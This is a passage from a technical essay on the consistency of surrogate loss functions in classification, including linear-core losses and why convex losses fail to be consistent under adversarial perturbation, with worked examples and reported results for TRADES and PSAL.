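excess error ≤ excess hinge loss

The logistic loss reaches its minimum of 0.673 at s = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and at s = 0 it is 0.693. A classifier that answers "dog" with a score just below zero therefore has an excess loss of only 0.02. For a general t, the excess loss of a wrong answer is at least

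((1 + t)/2) log(1 + t) + ((1 − t)/2) log(1 − t) ≥ t²/2

and averaging over inputs gives

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess logistic loss)

So an excess loss of 0.02 means an excess error of at most 0.02 with the hinge loss and at most 0.2 with the logistic loss. The blurry photo example shows that the logistic bound is nearly tight.

The square root comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. Near s = 0, a smooth loss on this photo is approximately φ(0) + tφ′(0)s + φ″(0)s²/2, so the trainer can reduce it by at most t²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) by moving s away from zero. For the logistic loss, this is t²/2. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proves that smooth margin losses in general have this square-root rate. The logistic loss is most curved at zero, although Mohri and Zhong attribute the rate to "vanishing curvature" in the introduction to their paper on linear-core losses. Their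 construction works because it removes the curvature at zero.

The hinge's better bound doesn't make training faster in theory. The bound for a smooth loss includes a square root, which turns the loss's 1/T convergence rate into a 1/√T rate for the error. The hinge also converges at 1/√T, so both losses have the same guaranteed rate for the error.

### Models that can't represent every function

These guarantees assume that the trainer can choose any function. Suppose the model is s = wx, with a single weight w, and the training set is 90% cats at x = 1 and 10% dogs at x = 20. Any positive w classifies all the cats correctly, for an error rate of 10%. But at w = 0 the average hinge loss increases with w at a rate of −0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, because each dog contributes 20 times as much to this rate as a cat. The hinge loss is smallest at w = −0.05, where the model gets every cat wrong, for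 an error rate of 90%. The logistic loss is also smallest at a negative w.

H-consistency requires the guarantee to hold within a given set of models H. Zhong recounts that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio found cases in 2013 where an H-consistent loss that lacked ordinary consistency did much better than a consistent one. Zhong also reports that Ben-David and colleagues argued in 2012 that the hinge gives linear models the best margin-based error guarantees of any convex loss.

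### Linear-core losses

Mohri and Zhong designed the linear-core loss, a straight line with smooth tails, to keep the hinge's linear bound without its corner. With logistic tails, the whole loss at margin m is

- 2 + 2 log(1 + e^(−1 − m)) for m below −1
- 1 − m + 2 log 2 for m from −1 to 1
- 2 log(1 + e^(1 − m)) for m above 1

The proof of the bound takes two steps. First, the average loss at an input is a constant minus ts on the straight part, so raising the score from 0 to 1 lowers it by t. Second, the loss is convex and slopes downwards at zero, so a score with the wrong sign has at least as high an average loss as a score of zero. A wrong answer therefore has an excess loss of at least t, as with the hinge. On the blurry photo the smallest excess loss for a wrong answer is 0.24, because the average loss keeps falling slightly along the tail, until s = 1.405.

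The straight part can run from −τ to τ instead of from −1 to 1. The excess error is then at most the excess loss divided by τ. As τ shrinks, this guarantee weakens and the loss approaches an ordinary smooth one.

Mohri and Zhong checked the rates by computing the exact excess error and excess loss for a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + δ, with δ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. The excess error was proportional to the excess linear-core loss, and to the square root of the excess logistic loss. With τ = 0.00001, the linear-core loss followed the logistic curve. This check confirms the arithmetic but involves no training.

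They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after corrupting some of the labels, with ambiguous images more likely to get a wrong label. They used a one-sided version of the loss, which is linear for every margin below 1. They tuned generalised cross-entropy, an existing loss for noisy labels, separately at each noise level. The table shows test accuracy.

| Share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Linear-core |
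|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20% | 83.23% | 84.24% |
| 30% | 77.83% | 77.90% | 80.52% |
| 40% | 72.88% | 72.93% | 75.49% |
| 50% | 61.08% | 61.14% | 63.57% |
| 60% | 37.50% | 37.57% | 39.86% |

The linear-core loss performed best at every noise level. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to its constant slope, which gives every mislabelled example the same limited influence, whereas cross-entropy gives more influence to the examples the model gets most badly wrong. The comparison leaves out a plain hinge, which has the same constant slope, so it can't show whether the smoothness helped. It also doesn't test the consistency bound, which concerns how close training gets to the minimum.

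The linear-core loss is convex, and that becomes a problem once an attacker can change the inputs.

### Why every convex loss can fail under attack

An attacker can change each input by up to ε, and the trainer minimises the largest surrogate loss within that distance. The robust error is one minus the robust accuracy.

Suppose half of the labels on a photo are "cat" and half are "dog". Any classifier is wrong at least half the time, and one that gives the same answer everywhere achieves a robust error of ½. For a convex loss φ, the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is at least φ(0). The attacker can always leave the photo alone, so the average loss under attack is also at least φ(0), and a score of zero everywhere reaches this minimum.

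A classifier might give the photo a small positive score s and every other point within ε a score of −s. If the label is "cat", the attacker moves the photo slightly and the model predicts "dog", and if the label is "dog", the model predicts "cat" on the unchanged photo. The margin under attack is −s in both cases, so the loss is φ(−s) and the robust error is 1. As s shrinks, φ(−s) approaches φ(0), the smallest possible value. The table shows this for the logistic loss, whose minimum here is 0.693.

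| Size of the score s | Logistic loss under attack | Robust error | Best possible robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 1 | ½ |
| 0.1 | 0.744 | 1 | ½ |
| 0.01 | 0.698 | 1 | ½ |
| 0.001 | 0.694 | 1 | ½ |

The loss isn't consistent under attack, because it converges to its minimum while the error stays at its maximum. No bound, however weak, can guarantee that the excess error goes to zero as the excess loss does. Without an attacker, an excess logistic loss of 0.005 limits the excess error to 0.1, but in the third row the same excess loss comes with an excess error of 0.5.

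Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex margin loss is consistent under attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) adapts Meunier and colleagues' example to labels spread evenly over a small ball, where the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other.

### An attacker can create the tie

Few real photos are labeled "cat" and "dog" equally often, but the failure can also occur with unambiguous labels. Suppose inputs are points on a line, half of the examples are cats at 0, half are dogs at 1.5, and the attacker can move each by up to 1. The attacker can move examples of both classes to 0.75, so whatever the model predicts there, it will be wrong on one class. The lowest possible robust error is again ½, and a model that always predicts "cat" achieves it.

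A natural classifier puts the boundary at 0.75, with score s to the left and −s to the right. It classifies every unaltered input correctly, but it is always wrong under attack because the attacker can push every cat and dog across the boundary. For a convex loss φ, the classifier's loss under attack is φ(−s), which again approaches the minimum as s shrinks.

The failure depends on the tie between the classes. If 60% of the examples are cats, always answering "cat" has a robust error of 0.4 and is the only best strategy. The hinge loss then has a minimum of 0.8, reached by giving every input a score of 1. Any classifier that lets the attacker flip the prediction on a cat has a loss of at least 1, so training to within 0.2 of the minimum produces a classifier whose prediction the attacker can't flip on any cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, "always cat" and "always dog" are equally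 good, and a convex loss is minimized by scores of zero, halfway between the two.

### The condition that decides consistency under attack

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition for two-class problems. They assume that φ is continuous, never negative, never increases with the margin and approaches zero for large margins. Such a loss is consistent under attack if and only if some a exists for which

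½φ(a) + ½φ(−a) < φ(0)

When both classes are equally likely for an input, a confident guess must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. The next table shows whether six losses meet this condition. The ρ-margin loss is min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ)). It equals 1 for every wrong prediction, falls linearly to 0 as the margin m goes from 0 to ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The shifted sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)) with τ > 0. The table uses ρ = 1 and τ = 1.

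| Loss | φ(0) | Average at a = 1 | Average at a = 3 | Consistent under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.813 | 1.549 | no |
| Linear-core, logistic tails | 2.386 | 2.386 | 3.254 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.551 | yes |

The ordinary sigmoid shows that giving up convexity isn't enough. Its values at a and −a add up to 1, so a score of zero is as good as any other on a tied input. Shifting the curve right by τ makes zero worse than the other scores. The ramp with corners at margins of −1 and 1 fails for the same reason as the sigmoid.

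The proof is difficult because the score at one point affects the loss of every input within ε, so inputs can't be treated separately. Frank and Niles-Weed get around this by proving a duality theorem, which states that the smallest loss a trainer can guarantee under attack equals the largest minimum loss an attacker can force by moving each data point by at most ε before the classifier is chosen. A sequence of classifiers that approaches the minimum loss under attack must therefore nearly minimise the ordinary loss on the attacker's worst-case data, and that data must be nearly the strongest attack on those classifiers.

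The condition matters in the last step. If it holds, scores in some band around zero give too high a loss on almost all of the worst-case data. The scores therefore stay away from zero, where the zero-one loss jumps. An attack that is nearly the strongest against the surrogate must then also be nearly the strongest against the prediction. If the condition fails, scores can approach zero, where the prediction can change with only a tiny difference in the surrogate loss.

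For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also prove the linear bound:

excess robust error ≤ excess ρ-margin loss under attack

The ρ-margin loss is at least 1 on every wrong prediction, so its average under attack is at least the robust error. The minimum of this average equals the minimum robust error, because when the score is beyond ρ in the right direction, the loss on an input is the share of the less common label. Subtracting this shared minimum from both sides gives the bound. In the tied-photo example, the flickering classifier has an excess loss and an excess error of ½ each. The paper leaves similar bounds for other losses as an open problem.

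Neither consistent loss is easy to train with. The ρ-margin loss is flat at every negative margin, so an example that the attacker has pushed across the boundary gives no gradient. The shifted sigmoid has a gradient everywhere, but with τ = 1 its slope at a margin of −2 is only 0.045, compared with 1 for the hinge.

### How the result was established

The first papers on this question contained errors that later papers corrected. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear models with weight vectors of length 1. For these models, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of γ can flip any prediction whose score is within γ of zero. A robust loss must therefore penalise scores inside that band, but minimising a convex loss can place uncertain inputs there. Bao and colleagues showed that no convex loss is calibrated for this problem and described non-convex losses that are. They also concluded that these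 calibrated losses were consistent.

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Its counterexample places data on a disk and labels it with a linear rule, then flips labels at a higher rate on one side than the other. The linear rule remains the most robust linear classifier, but any continuous margin loss is lower for a classifier far from it. So for linear models, no continuous margin loss is consistent for every distribution.

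Bao and colleagues then issued a corrigendum because they had used the wrong definition of calibration, taking the minimum loss over all inputs instead of at each input. Their main results held with small changes, but they withdrew the claim about consistency. In an example from the corrigendum with an attack radius of 0.1, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge left 10.4% of the points within reach of the attacker, compared with 1.2% for the best one under a shifted ramp. The hinge classifier made fewer mistakes on unaltered points.

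The 2021 counterexample is about linear models, whereas Frank and Niles-Weed's 2023 theorem allows every function. The two results therefore don't conflict, although they seem to because, according to the abstract of the 2021 paper, no continuous surrogate is consistent under attack without assumptions on the data.

Meunier and colleagues objected that both earlier groups counted a score of exactly zero as a mistake for either label. Under that rule, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because the score that minimises the loss on a tied photo is zero, which has an error of 1. Meunier and colleagues instead assigned zero to one of the classes, as a real classifier would, and showed that convex losses still fail under attack. The objection matters little for Bao and colleagues' result, since an attacker can flip a linear model's prediction on every input near the boundary whichever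 class zero belongs to. It also doesn't affect the flickering classifier, whose scores are never exactly zero.

Meunier and colleagues also proposed the shifted sigmoid and similar losses. They proved that these losses are calibrated under attack and conjectured that they are consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture a year later.

### When convex losses still work

Consistency has to hold for every data distribution, so a single bad one rules a loss out, but someone training a classifier only needs it to hold for their own. Meunier and colleagues prove that on any distribution where some classifier has zero robust error, every loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack. In that case, the attacker cannot move a cat and a dog to the same point. The model can therefore choose its score around each example without affecting the others, and the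 argument that considers one input at a time applies again.

In a second case, from Bao and colleagues, a convex loss can be calibrated for linear models under attack if the more common label at every input leads by at least some fixed amount. This condition isn't enough for consistency with flexible models. The cats at 0 and dogs at 1.5 have completely certain labels, but the attacker can still mix them at 0.75. Consistency depends on how certain the labels remain after the attacker has moved the data.

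### Smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to turn the theory into a training method. They start from the worst-case loss and split it into the loss on the unaltered input and the increase that the attack causes. If the loss never changes faster than ν times the margin, the increase is at most ν times the drop in the margin. This gives the smooth adversarial loss for two classes:

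φ(clean margin) + ν × (clean margin − smallest margin within ε)

For example, if an attack can lower a margin from 2 to 0.5, ν is 1 and φ is the base-2 logistic loss, the total is 0.18 + 1.5 = 1.68. With more classes, the first term adds up the losses against every rival class, and the second term becomes the length of the largest change the attacker can make to the list of margins.

TRADES, the best-known method of this type, also adds a penalty to an ordinary loss, based on how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities. The 2023 paper constructs a problem where a linear classifier with zero robust error exists, but TRADES gives a different one whatever the penalty's weight. The smooth adversarial loss gives the one with zero robust error if φ is the ρ-margin loss.

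The paper then tests other choices of φ in training, using logistic and exponential losses that lie above the ρ-margin loss. The next table compares this method, PSAL, with carefully tuned TRADES at a budget of 8/255 and without extra training data. Each figure is a mean over three runs, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. The network names give the depth and width, so the first network is the largest.

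| Data set and network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, PSAL | Robust, TRADES | Robust, PSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% | 86.63% | 57.05% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% | 86.71% | 56.70% | 57.13% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% | 86.07% | 55.19% | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% | 62.25% | 29.93% | 30.63% |
| SVHN (house numbers), WRN-34-20 | 93.03% | 94.31% | 57.84% | 58.08% |

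PSAL improved clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 0.7. Under a weaker attack, 40 steps of PGD on the margin, its lead in robust accuracy was 1.1 to 2.7 points. Most of that lead disappeared under AutoAttack, so part of it came from models that were harder for PGD in particular to break. The 0.24-point gain in robust accuracy on SVHN is close to the variation between runs.

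These gains more likely come from the new penalty, which acts on the logits instead of the probabilities, than from consistency. With a logistic φ, the smooth adversarial loss fails on the tied photo just as the ordinary logistic loss does. The flickering classifier has a clean loss of ½φ(s) + ½φ(−s) and an average penalty of νs. Both approach their smallest values as s shrinks, but the robust error stays at 1. The paper's guarantee for this case compares the trained loss with the minimum of a different loss, the worst-case ρ-margin loss, so minimising the trained loss doesn't have to bring the difference to zero.

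### What this means for training with cross-entropy

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, so the theorems apply directly to ordinary adversarial training. In both papers, Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of consistency may explain why robust accuracy stays so far below clean accuracy.

The 2023 paper itself gives evidence against this explanation. It notes that a network can reach 100% robust accuracy if its training data include the test images, so some classifier is perfectly robust on all of these images. If the same is true of the whole distribution, then by Meunier and colleagues' result, the two-class logistic loss is consistent there, and the failure of convex losses can't explain the difference. But uncollected images could still contain ties, which a check on a finite set can't rule out.

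Finite data probably matter more than whether the loss is consistent. Consistency describes what happens when training gets arbitrarily close to the minimum loss over the whole distribution. A network that fits its training images perfectly but fails on 40% of new ones under attack is far from that limit. The measured loss is also only an estimate, because PGD may miss the worst point within the budget. With three or more classes, even the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy may not cause a misclassification when another perturbation within the budget would.

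The measured differences are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, replacing TRADES with PSAL raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point on every network. Keeping TRADES but using the largest of the three networks instead of the smallest raised it by 1.9 points. A fair test of the theory would be to train the same network with cross-entropy and with a loss that meets Frank and Niles-Weed's condition, such as the shifted sigmoid, on data where the attacker can bring the classes together. The 2023 comparison isn't such a test, because its logistic and exponential losses are convex too.
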